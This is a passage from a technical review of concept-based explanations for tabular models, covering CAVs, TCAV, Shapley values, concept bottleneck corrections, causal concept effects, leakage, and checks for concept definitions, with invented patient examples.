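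The same could happen in a hospital table if an analyst separately compares patients with high potassium and patients with low potassium to the same healthy controls. Both CAVs might mainly represent being ill. Comparing the two patient groups directly would remove what they have in common, but the resulting vector would describe the difference between high and low potassium, not how either group differs from the healthy controls.

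Someone who chooses the controls could also manipulate the score. Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice of control examples rather arbitrary. To explore the worst case, they altered a CAV for an image network so that the sensitivities of selected classes moved towards a chosen sign. They changed the vector directly, so their attack doesn't show how far someone could shift the score by choosing control rows. Still, a company that wants a favourable fairness result could try several control sets and report the best one, unless the auditor fixes the set in advance.

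### The same choice in Shapley values

Researchers face a similar choice when they measure the importance of single columns. The Shapley value, a popular measure, gives each column a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. A column's share is how much revealing its value changes the expected prediction, averaged over every order in which the row's values could be revealed one at a time.

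There are two common ways to treat the columns that are still hidden. The conditional version averages over the values they usually have, given the columns already revealed. The marginal version draws their values from the whole table and ignores the revealed columns.

A person whose age and experience are both one standard deviation above average gets a score of 1 from the model that uses only experience, compared with an average of 0. In the conditional version, revealing age first raises the expected score to 0.8, because older people usually have more experience. Revealing experience then adds 0.2. In the other order, experience adds 1 and age adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, age gets 0.4 and experience gets 0.6. In the marginal version, age gets 0 and experience gets 1.

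The conditional version resembles a CAV computed from the difference of means, because both give age credit for its correlation with experience. The marginal version resembles the classifier that found the true boundary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general. They call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data". In one example, they trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the conditional version gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with columns in the model.

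They also compared the versions on two practical tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans. The researchers ranked each applicant's columns by importance and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This strongly supports using the marginal version to explain a particular model's decision, but the test also favours that version because, in a linear model, a column's marginal value is exactly how much the score changes when only that column is set to its average.

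The second task was to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use one gene from each group of correlated genes. The conditional version found more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had not used.

Wilming and colleagues showed that for data with a suppressor, such as the calibration error, both versions give credit to a column that is unrelated to the outcome, so even the conditional version does not purely measure association. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that the marginal version also evaluates the model on combinations of values unlike anything in the training data, such as a very young person with decades of experience. A long step along the classifier's vector leads to similar combinations,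 a problem that also matters when someone changes one concept and keeps the others fixed.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the versions as controversial. Chen and colleagues' advice to choose by purpose seems sensible for CAVs too. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the model used, so a score that credits age because of its link with experience would mislead them. An auditor looking for substitutes for age would want to see that link, but would then have to check which columns produce it and whether the model uses them.

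## What happens when one concept is changed and the others are kept?

When a user overwrites one concept in a bottleneck model and the concepts are correlated, the new combination may describe a kind of patient who hardly exists. Suppose a hospital has these 1,000 invented patients:

| Obese | Diabetic | High blood pressure | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 72 |
| yes | yes | no | 48 |
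| yes | no | yes | 168 |
| yes | no | no | 112 |
| no | yes | yes | 9 |
| no | yes | no | 21 |
| no | no | yes | 171 |
| no | no | no | 399 |

If a patient has all three conditions and the user changes only "obese" to false, the model has to predict for a combination that only nine of the 1,000 patients have. It must rely on very few cases or extrapolate from more common ones. Those nine may also be ill for other reasons. Some might have type 1 diabetes, which has little to do with weight, and would be a poor guide to how the original patient would fare at a healthy weight.

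The other two concepts may also need to change, depending on why the user changed "obese". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the input to switch the concept on or off. A correction gives the model better information about the same patient, while an edit describes a different patient.

### Correcting a record and treating a patient

The two can lead to different predictions. Suppose that obesity makes diabetes more likely and that diabetes has no effect on weight. Ignoring blood pressure, let the predicted risk of heart disease be 5%, plus 10 percentage points for obesity and 10 for diabetes. The model is given only a blood test showing that the patient has diabetes. Of the 150 diabetic patients in the table, 120 are obese, so the patient has an 80% chance of being obese, and the expected risk is 5 + 8 + 10 = 23%.

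Now suppose the laboratory finds that it mixed up two samples and this patient has no diabetes. Only 280 of the 850 patients without diabetes are obese, so the probability of obesity should fall to 33%. If a treatment had instead removed the patient's diabetes and changed nothing else, the probability of obesity would still be 80%:

| What happened | Probability of obesity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
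| The test was right | 80% | 23% |
| The laboratory corrected its mistake | 33% | 8.3% |
| A treatment removed the diabetes | 80% | 13% |

Overwriting "diabetic" and keeping everything else gives 13%, which is right for the treatment but too high for the correction. A model needs information about how often the concepts occur together to handle the correction. To handle the treatment, it also needs information about which concepts affect which. This is usually given as a causal graph, where an arrow from one concept to another means that the first directly affects the second.

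### Corrections that update related concepts

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model in which correcting one concept also updates the others. For each input, a network predicts the log-odds of every concept. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The network treats them as uncertain and jointly normal, so it predicts a mean μ for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the concepts vary together. If a user corrects concept i to the log-odds η, the mean for another concept j becomes

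new μⱼ = μⱼ + (Σᵢⱼ / Σᵢᵢ) × (η − μᵢ)

For example, suppose the log-odds are 1 for "obese" and 0.4 for "diabetic", each with a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2.4. Correcting "obese" to −3 lowers it by 4, so "diabetic" falls by (2.4 / 4) × 4 = 2.4, to −2. At these central values, the probability of diabetes drops from 60% to 12%.

The user only says "not obese", so the program has to choose the −3. Ordinary bottleneck models often use the 5th percentile of the training data for "no" and the 95th for "yes". When a correction also affects other concepts, this can move them in the wrong direction. If the network had already put "obese" at −3.5, confirming that the patient is not obese would raise it to −3 and make diabetes more likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues only allow changes in the direction of the user's answer, and they limit the size of the change so that it doesn't outweigh what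 the network predicted for the other concepts.

They tested the method on an artificial table with 50,000 rows, 1,500 columns and 100 concepts. The outcome depended only on the concepts. In one version of the model, the covariance matrix varied from row to row, and in another it was the same for every row. Before any corrections, the models were about equally accurate:

| Model | Concept accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
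|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| Stochastic, one matrix for all rows | 61.6% | 58.4% |
| Stochastic, a matrix for each row | 62.4% | 59.0% |
| Autoregressive, which predicts each concept from the earlier ones | 62.2% | 59.6% |

The researchers then corrected concepts one by one, starting with those whose predictions were least certain. Both kinds of accuracy rose faster in the stochastic models than in the ordinary one. The autoregressive model also improved on the ordinary one, but it matched the stochastic models only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. It was about 14 times slower at making predictions on a set of bird pictures.

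The artificial table suits the method unusually well. Vandenhirtz and colleagues generated the concepts from jointly normal log-odds, as the model assumes. Ten shared factors account for about 95% of the variance in those log-odds, so correcting a few concepts provides a lot of information about the rest. Corrections would probably help less in a hospital table whose concepts are less correlated.

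The method handles the laboratory's mistake correctly, because lowering "diabetic" also lowers "obese". It would also lower "obese" after a successful treatment, which would be wrong.

### Corrections inside an ordinary network

Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to make corrections in a network that someone trained without concepts. The method needs a smaller set of rows with concept labels and has three steps:

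1. Train a second model, called a probe, to predict the concepts from the activations z of one layer.
2. When a user supplies concept values, search for new activations z′ that fit those values according to the probe but stay close to z.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get the new prediction.

The second step minimises

λ × (probe's concept error at z′) + distance(z, z′)

where a larger λ gives more weight to the user's concept values. Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 1), and the probe computes the log-odds of "obese" as 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − 2, which gives 1. The nearest activations with log-odds of −1 are (1.4, −0.2), a step of length 2 against the direction (0.8, 0.6). With a linear probe and one concept, the method therefore moves the activations along a CAV. Unlike TCAV, which measures the effect of a tiny step, it takes a step large enough to change the concept.

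The user sets a value for every concept. If the user changes "obese" and leaves the other concepts as the probe predicted them, the search favors activations that preserve those predictions. It can then produce activations for the rare patient described above, or activations that no real patient would have. Staying close to z limits the size of the change but doesn't ensure that the result is realistic.

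Marcinkevičs and colleagues measure a network's "intervenability" as the average drop in its prediction error after such corrections. They also fine-tune networks to increase intervenability. In the simplest version, they retrain only the layers after z, so the probe remains valid.

The experiments used three kinds of artificial table. In one, the concepts contain everything in the columns that matters for the outcome. In another, a hidden cause produces both the columns and the concepts, and the concepts determine the outcome. In the third, the columns also affect the outcome directly, so the concepts are incomplete. Across the artificial tables and images, fine-tuning made corrections to the concepts considerably more effective. On chest x-rays, fine-tuned networks could respond to corrections as well as bottleneck models did while predicting more accurately. The three kinds of table differ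 in how the concepts relate to the outcome, so they do not test what happens when the concepts depend on one another in different ways.

### The causal concept effect

To measure what a change in the world would do to a model's predictions, Goyal and colleagues proposed the causal concept effect (CaCE) in 2019. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes it as the change in expected output when a concept is switched on or off, averaged over all samples:

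CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(X) is the model's output for an input X, and do(C = 1) means that an outside intervention gives everyone the concept C, which also changes whatever C affects. Conditioning on C = 1 would only select the people who already have the concept.

In the example above, if everyone were obese, 30% would be diabetic and the average predicted risk would be 5 + 10 + 3 = 18%. If nobody were obese, 5% would be diabetic and the average would be 5.5%. The causal effect of obesity is therefore 12.5 percentage points. Overwriting "obese" alone changes the prediction by 10 points. The causal effect of diabetes is also 10 points, but diabetic patients have an average prediction 14.7 points higher than other patients because more of them are obese.

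These are averages over a population and don't predict what will happen to one patient. Someone who already has diabetes may still have it after losing weight.

Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect by generating inputs with and without the concept and running the classifier on both. For a table, the generator would need information about which columns the concept affects. CTGAN, the generator from the earlier census experiments, cannot learn this from the table alone. If it were used to generate patients without diabetes, even a perfect version would produce rows in which 33% are obese, as in the laboratory's correction, whereas 80% should be obese if the rows are to represent treated patients.

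### A causal explainer for fraud scores

Bento and colleagues built an explainer that is a second model imitating a fraud model's score. *DiConStruct* adds a causal graph to this kind of explainer, so that its concepts can affect one another as well as the score.

A network first estimates a separate contribution u for each concept from the transaction's columns. Each concept's log-odds then combine this contribution with those of its parents, the concepts with arrows pointing to it:

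log-odds of concept k = bₖ + log-odds(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ × log-odds of parent j

The imitated score comes from a similar sum over its own parents. The weights w are either the same for every transaction ("global") or different for each one ("local"). Some versions also train the contributions to be statistically independent, because any remaining dependence would suggest a common cause missing from the graph.

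To explain a score, the method sets one concept to present or absent and measures how much the score changes. *DiConStruct* calls this the total concept effect, but it describes the last step as keeping the other concept predictions fixed. Suppose that "suspicious device" has log-odds of 2 and affects "suspicious email" with a weight of 0.5, and that the other terms in the sum for "suspicious email" add up to −1. The log-odds of "suspicious email" are then 0, a probability of 50%. If we set the log-odds of "suspicious device" to −3, those of "suspicious email" should fall to −2.5, or about 8%. If "suspicious email" is kept at 50% instead, the result includes only the device's direct effect on the score and omits its effect through "suspicious email".

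#### The fraud data and the teachers

The researchers had about 5.5 million transactions from an online retailer, 2% of them fraudulent. They explained two fraud-detection models, a neural network and LightGBM, and trained the explainers on 460,000 transactions that the fraud system was most uncertain about. The concepts were good customer history, high-speed ordering, and suspicious delivery, device, email and items.

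Fraud analysts had labelled 2,643 transactions with these concepts. The researchers used 1,934 of them to train random forests called concept teachers, 203 to tune the teachers and 506 for testing. The teachers also received information that exists only after a transaction, such as which fraud rules it triggered and what reviewers decided. The teachers then gave each of the 460,000 transactions a probability for every concept, and the explainers learned from those probabilities.

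The teachers had an average AUC of 75.7% on the analysts' test labels. A network trained on the teachers' labels reached 78.5%, so the much larger set of imperfect labels was useful. The explainers' concept accuracy of about 82% is roughly what always answering "no" would achieve, because on average a concept was present in only 18% of the labelled transactions.

#### How closely the explainers match the scores

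The researchers compared graphs from three causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from data, with a graph that had no arrows between concepts. Fidelity is again one minus the average difference between the two scores. These are the test results without the independence training:

| Graph | Global weights, neural network | Global weights, LightGBM | Local weights, neural network | Local weights, LightGBM |
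|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA-LiNGAM | 96.4% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| NO TEARS | 96.6% | 92.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| PC | 96.1% | 92.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| No arrows between concepts | 96.4% | 92.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The local versions match the scores almost perfectly, largely because they can receive the original score as an input, so their fidelity is weak evidence that the concepts explain anything. The global versions are a fairer test. They did about as well as a bottleneck model that was trained to imitate the neural network's score and reached 96.2%.

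The graph without arrows did as well as the others, so high fidelity does not show that the arrows are correct. *DiConStruct* suggests that experts could draw a graph and revise it when fidelity or concept accuracy is low, but in these results they could not have used fidelity to detect a wrong arrow.

The arrows between fraud concepts may also not be causal. A suspicious device probably does not cause a suspicious email address. More likely, a thief is responsible for both. The graph contains the model's fraud score but not whether the transaction was actually fraudulent, so an arrow between two concepts may reflect this missing common cause.

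### What a wrong arrow does

If the arrow in the patient example were reversed, so that diabetes causes obesity, the model would fit the table equally well. But it would predict that treating diabetes lowers the probability of obesity from 80% to 33%. It would therefore predict a risk of 8.3% after treatment instead of 13%, which overstates the benefit. It would also underestimate the effect of obesity, at 10 points instead of 12.5, because in the reversed model preventing obesity would not prevent diabetes.

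Since data alone often cannot settle the direction of an arrow, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, also used a language model. An algorithm first found which concepts were linked and left some directions open. The language model, with access to relevant documents, then chose a direction for each open link or removed it. The researchers asked every question ten times and took the most common answer. They checked the results on artificial data from five published networks with known arrows:

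| Network | True arrows | Mistakes from data alone | Mistakes after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on Sachs and not at all on Hailfinder. These networks have been public for years, so the model may have seen the right answers during training. It would not have that advantage with a hospital's own concepts.

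Their model was about as accurate with the learned graph as with the true one, so accurate predictions of the outcome do not rule out wrong arrows either.

They also used the causal concept effect to test whether a user could block an unfair influence. In altered data on face pictures, "attractive" affected "should be hired" only through "qualified". Fixing "qualified" reduced the effect of "attractive" to zero in their model, but the effect remained at 12% to 22% in ordinary bottleneck models, where every concept connects directly to the outcome. Their model's effect was zero because its graph has no other path from "attractive" to "should be hired". The model would still show no effect if the graph had wrongly left out a direct arrow between them.

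### Corrections that follow a causal graph

De Felice and colleagues found that correcting a few concepts improved the remaining predictions more in their model than in the alternatives. In their model, a correction affects only the concepts that depend on the corrected one. This avoids spreading the correction through accidental correlations, but it also discards information. After the laboratory's mistake, such a model would correct "diabetic" but leave the probability of obesity at 80%.

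*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) combines the probability the graph implies after a correction with the one a network predicts from the input. It multiplies the two probabilities, each raised to a power that sets its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a patient an 80% chance of diabetes, but the graph gives 5% after a user corrects "obese" to false. With both powers set to 0.5, the combined probability is about 31%.

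On the Asia and Sachs data, all the models compared performed similarly, with the researchers' model slightly ahead. The inputs were the true concept values, compressed by a network and mixed with noise, so they were easier to work with than hospital records. The advantage was much larger when the network's predictions were unreliable. On pictures of upside-down digits, the researchers' model was 23 percentage points more accurate than the next best after one correction. It had the correct graph for those pictures because the researchers had used that graph to generate the data.

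Chen and Zhao and De Felice and colleagues all correct causes before their effects. By the time they correct "diabetic", "obese" is already right, so there is nothing left to infer about it. In that case, updating by correlation and updating by cause give the same probabilities, provided the graph is correct and has no hidden common causes. The tests therefore don't show which method is better when a doctor corrects "diabetic" first, as in the laboratory example.

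A graph can also guide corrections when its links are not claimed to be causal. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the designer specifies which concepts may influence one another, and a correction does not change unrelated concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) passes corrections from broad concepts to narrower ones, which fixed 19% more wrong image classifications than an existing bottleneck model.

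Updating related concepts can also introduce errors. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that these updates helped most when users corrected only a few concepts. On animal pictures, however, the first corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall, and the predictions recovered only after further corrections.

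## How can a concept definition be tested before its explanations are trusted?

Most of these methods produce an explanation even when the concept behind it is faulty. Two random sets of rows still yield a vector and a score, and a bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly while its concept values also carry other information. Researchers have developed checks for such problems, but mostly on images. *Measuring What Matters* lists the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. None of them is tabular; nine contain images and one contains restaurant reviews.

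### Whether the model represents the concept

A CAV is useful only if its classifier can also tell which rows have the concept among rows kept out of training. Suppose it classifies 26 of 40 such rows correctly, and 20 of the 40 have the concept. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Accuracy is harder to judge when there are more rows without the concept than with it, or the reverse. If only 5% of the rows have the concept, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time.

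Shuffling the labels gives a fair comparison in both cases. The analyst randomly reassigns the "yes" and "no" labels to rows, keeping the number of each, then trains a new classifier and records its accuracy on held-out rows. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the range of accuracies that chance alone produces. A concept passes if its real classifier is more accurate than at least 95% of those trained on shuffled labels. If an analyst tests 20 meaningless concepts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, so an analyst testing many concepts needs a stricter threshold.

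Some evidence from tables suggests that a concept classifier's accuracy on held-out rows is informative. In Pendyala and Choi's artificial data, the classifiers for irrelevant columns failed, as they should. A failure on real data is harder to interpret, as with the concept of sex in the kidney-injury network. Passing means little for a concept such as "under 25" in an early layer, because that layer has probably kept the information in the age column.

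### A search for diagnosis neurons in TabPFN

An analyst can also look for a concept in single neurons, the entries in a layer's list of activations. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) does this for TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables. The title refers to the neuroscience idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

The data were records of emergency department visits, each described by 64 columns such as vital signs, the main complaint and earlier admissions. TabPFN predicted four outcomes from these columns, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.88. The concepts were diagnosis codes, ranging from single conditions such as cardiogenic shock to 24 broad groups.

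For every neuron and diagnosis, Knauer and Rodner estimated the mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis. They then computed two quantities:

surprisal = −ln(share of neurons with at least as much mutual information for this diagnosis)

selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all diagnoses

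TabPFN had 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in total. The neuron with the most information about a diagnosis therefore has a surprisal of −ln(1/2304) = 7.74, while a neuron in the middle of the ranking has 0.69. If a neuron has a surprisal of 6 for heart disease and 1 for each of two other diagnoses, its selectivity for heart disease is 6/(6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. A neuron that responded to only one diagnosis would have a selectivity of 1.

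For each outcome, the researchers picked the neuron and diagnosis with the best combination of the two:

| Outcome | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
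| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are statistically significant. The highest selectivity was 0.73, so Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cell. They also note that their test assumes independence between neurons and between diagnoses, although neurons in one layer share inputs and diagnosis codes form a hierarchy.

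The p-values depend entirely on selectivity. To correct for testing many pairs, the researchers multiply each p-value by twice the number of neurons times the number of diagnoses. The smallest p-value that surprisal can give is 1/2304, which this correction always raises above 1. Even the top-ranked neuron in the last row therefore could not reach significance through its surprisal.

The meaning of these neurons is also uncertain. The neuron for transport accidents in the second row was most closely related to recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the urgency of the case. Knauer and Rodner suggest that it may represent signs of a chest injury from an accident. But recent hospital stays don't indicate an accident, so the neuron could just as well represent patients who are generally ill.

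In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) later built an interactive tool for such searches and improved the test by shuffling the patients while keeping each patient's diagnoses together, which preserves the links between codes. The tool uses mutual information without converting it to a ranking and defines selectivity as one diagnosis's share of a neuron's total, so its selectivity values are not comparable with those in the table above. In both versions, selectivity tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter.

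With this test, fewer than 1% of the neurons in a newer TabPFN responded significantly to particular diagnoses. The strongest neurons responded to conditions such as depression, heart failure and fluid disorders. None of these responded to congenital malformations or transport accidents. This result is a reason not to rely on the earlier neurons, though it is not a failed replication, because the model and the definitions had also changed.

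Neither study tested whether changing a neuron's activation changes the prediction. Searching neurons one at a time can also miss a concept that many neurons represent together, which a CAV could detect.

### Whether a second run gives the same answer

A TCAV score can change when the analyst draws a new control set. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a concept that scores 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would change the conclusion from a positive influence to no influence.

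In their experiments on Adult, the total variance of the CAV's entries depended on the number of control rows, N. For "female" in one layer, the variance closely followed 4.75/N, so increasing N from 10 to 300 reduced it from about 0.48 to 0.016. For "male" in the same layer, the best-fitting curve was 6.74/N + 0.28, which never falls below 0.28. The experiments stopped at 300 rows, so more rows might have reduced the variance further, but an analyst cannot assume that a few hundred are enough.

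For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues derived the covariance of the CAV, which shows how much a small concept set limits its precision:

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here n₁ is the number of control rows, n₂ is the number of concept rows, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how much the activations vary within each set. If the activations vary equally in both sets, 300 control rows and 30 concept rows give a variance proportional to 1/300 + 1/30 ≈ 0.037. Using ten times as many control rows would lower this only to 0.034, while using twice as many concept rows would lower it to 0.020. To estimate the error from the concept set, the analyst has to redraw that set too, for example by repeatedly sampling 30 rows with replacement from the original 30.

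Because a stable vector doesn't stop sensitivities near zero from changing sign, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count with a gradual score:

score = average of Φ(κS/τ) over the rows of a class

S is a row's sensitivity, and τ is the standard deviation of S across repeated samples of the examples. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and κ controls how steep the score is. With κ = 1, a row with S/τ = 0.1 contributes 0.54 and one with S/τ = −0.1 contributes 0.46, whereas the original score counts them as 1 and 0. If positive and negative signs were equally likely beforehand, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the row's true sensitivity is positive.

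The improvement is easiest to calculate for a row whose true sensitivity is zero. These are the variances of its contribution under the paper's model, for a fixed number of examples:

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Original count, one vector from all the examples | 0.250 |
| Average of five counts, each from a fifth of the examples | 0.050 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 0.5, one vector | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1, one vector | 0.083 |

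With κ = 0.5, the expected score is the same as for the five averaged counts, but the variance is about a third lower. Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise using all the examples for one vector. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to average several runs was for the original count, so it doesn't conflict with this.

The tests of α-TCAV used only bird pictures. Smoothing hardly changed the concepts' ranking, so it matters mainly for concepts whose influence is close to neutral.

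The choice of control set had a larger effect on some scores. Comparing all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it mixes differences due to the attribute with differences between species. When Schnoor and colleagues instead averaged the differences within each species, some results changed considerably. For a census table, the equivalent is to match people under 25 with older people of the same marital status. An analyst should compute the score with each reasonable control set and report any disagreement.

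### Whether a predicted concept carries extra information

A bottleneck model usually passes on its concepts as probabilities, which leaves room for leakage. Suppose a model has to flag patients who are obese or diabetic. Half the patients are obese and, independently, half are diabetic. The model gives these values for "obese":

| Patient | Predicted "obese" | Needs a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Obese, with or without diabetes | 0.9 | yes |
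| Diabetic but not obese | 0.4 | yes |
| Neither | 0.1 | no |

Every obesity value is correct when rounded to yes or no. But the difference between 0.4 and 0.1, which both round to no, reveals whether a patient has diabetes, so the model can flag patients perfectly from this one number. If a doctor confirms that a diabetic patient is not obese and sets the value to 0, the information about diabetes is lost and the model may drop the flag.

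Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this by comparing the predicted concept with the true one:

concepts-task leakage = I(predicted concept, outcome)/H(outcome) − I(true concept, outcome)/H(outcome)

Here, I is mutual information and H is entropy, the total uncertainty about the outcome. Each fraction is the share of that uncertainty removed by knowing the concept, and a negative difference counts as zero. In the example, knowing whether a patient is truly obese removes 38% of the uncertainty about the flag, while knowing the predicted value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information the predicted concepts contain about one another with how much the true concepts do.

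In one test on an artificial table, two models had concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and outcome accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model did as well as a final stage trained on true concepts, but the second was 30 percentage points less accurate. The usual accuracy figures did not reveal this problem, but both leakage measures were higher for the second model.

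Across many models trained on that table, concepts-task leakage correlated at 0.75 with the accuracy lost in this way. The correlation fell to 0.54 in a version with more closely related concepts, so the measure may be less reliable for hospital tables with many related conditions. When true labels exist, a simpler check is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was probably using extra information, but Parisini and colleagues warn that good performance after the replacement does not rule out leakage.

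Leakage has also been found to increase when training gives too little weight to the concepts, or when the concept values can vary over a wide range. An incomplete list of concepts also causes leakage. If the list lacks something important, such as whether a cancer has spread, the model can encode that information in the values for tumour grade.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete. It calls leakage benign if the model keeps the extra information separate from the concept values that users overwrite, so that a correction doesn't erase that information. To encourage this separation, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions when all the concepts are set to their true values.

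On bird pictures with 22 labelled concepts, a model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two restricted models trained from different random starts. User corrections also improved the larger model's predictions.

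These results disprove the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective. But the larger model's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy depend on 500 unnamed numbers. In a loan model, such numbers could stand in for age or race. Espinosa Zarlenga considers concerns about such shortcuts legitimate but attributes them to neural networks in general. A rejected applicant would still need to know how much of the decision the named concepts explain. A bank could at least report its model's accuracy with and without the unnamed numbers.

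A concept that a program computes exactly from columns cannot leak in this way. "Under 25" is 1 for every 24-year-old, so its value cannot carry extra information about them. This protection ends if a network predicts the rule's result as a probability, as in Feedzai's fraud models, or if the final stage also receives the original columns.

Exact concepts also help find the source of errors. The benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* can present the same artificial task as pictures, text or a table. The table contains the true value of every concept, so any remaining mistakes must come from something other than concept detection, such as a missing concept or a poor final stage.

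### Whether the concept depends on the right columns

A network can also predict a concept accurately from columns that have little to do with its meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* used masking tests and found this problem in some bottleneck models. Such tests are easier to set up for tables when the concept's definition already names the relevant columns.

Suppose a network predicts "high blood pressure" from a patient's pressure readings, age, weight and prescriptions. An analyst could change some of the columns and record the new prediction. Here are invented results for one patient:

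| Change | Predicted probability of high blood pressure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Normal pressure readings, all other columns kept | 0.80 |
| Pressure readings kept, other columns taken from a healthy 25-year-old | 0.45 |

This network relies more on age, weight and prescriptions than on the readings, so the name "high blood pressure" is misleading. The analyst would need to repeat the test on many patients and take the replacement values from people with similar readings. Otherwise the result may show only how the network handles unrealistic combinations of values.

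For a CAV, the analyst can change one column and measure how far the activations move along the vector:

movement = v · (f(new row) − f(old row))

If changing a person's marital status causes more movement along the "under 25" vector than changing their age from 40 to 24, the vector mainly represents marital status. This comparison would expose the kind of error in the earlier example with age and work experience.

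A concept without its own column, such as "female" in Lage and Doshi-Velez's table, needs a different test because no columns are obviously the right ones to compare with the others.

### Whether people make better decisions

A concept can pass all these checks and still be of no use to the people who receive the explanation. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two online studies, neither of which used tabular data. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow in pictures.

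Each person classified ten items. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. They randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support, with these results for the emails:

| Support | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The model's answer | 81% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% |
| The answer and six concepts that the user could change | 83% |

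All three kinds of support helped, with no statistically significant differences between them. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its answer with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong.

Together, the studies found that concepts, especially ones users could change, can improve accuracy more than the model's answer alone. This happened only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and changed some of them. Incorrect concepts may have reduced trust in the model.

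The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly a matter of opinion, and so is a tabular concept like "financially secure". "Under 25" is easy to verify but may add no information beyond the age column. The most useful tabular concepts probably combine many columns in a way that users can still check against the row.

The number of concepts also matters. Earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that people may find models with many concepts impractical. Bogani and colleagues cited this work and used only six concepts to limit mental effort. An XNNTab explanation would involve about 29 active units for each person in the Adult dataset.

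### Checks for a tabular concept

An analyst could run the checks in this order, starting with those that need no access to the model:

1. Write down the rule or labelling instructions and the control set. Ask two intended users to label a few dozen rows, and compare their answers with the definition.
2. Count the rows in both sets and hold some back for testing. If the concept set is very small, broaden the definition or find more rows.
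3. Compare the CAV's accuracy on held-out rows with that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels, using a stricter limit if there are many concepts.
4. Recompute the score with resampled concept rows and with each reasonable control set. Discard the result if its sign keeps changing.
5. Change the columns in the definition, then the other columns, and see which changes move the activations or the predicted concept more.
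6. If a network predicts the concept, replace its predictions with true values and check whether the outcome predictions get worse.
7. Test whether the explanation helps its users make better decisions, including in cases where the model is wrong.
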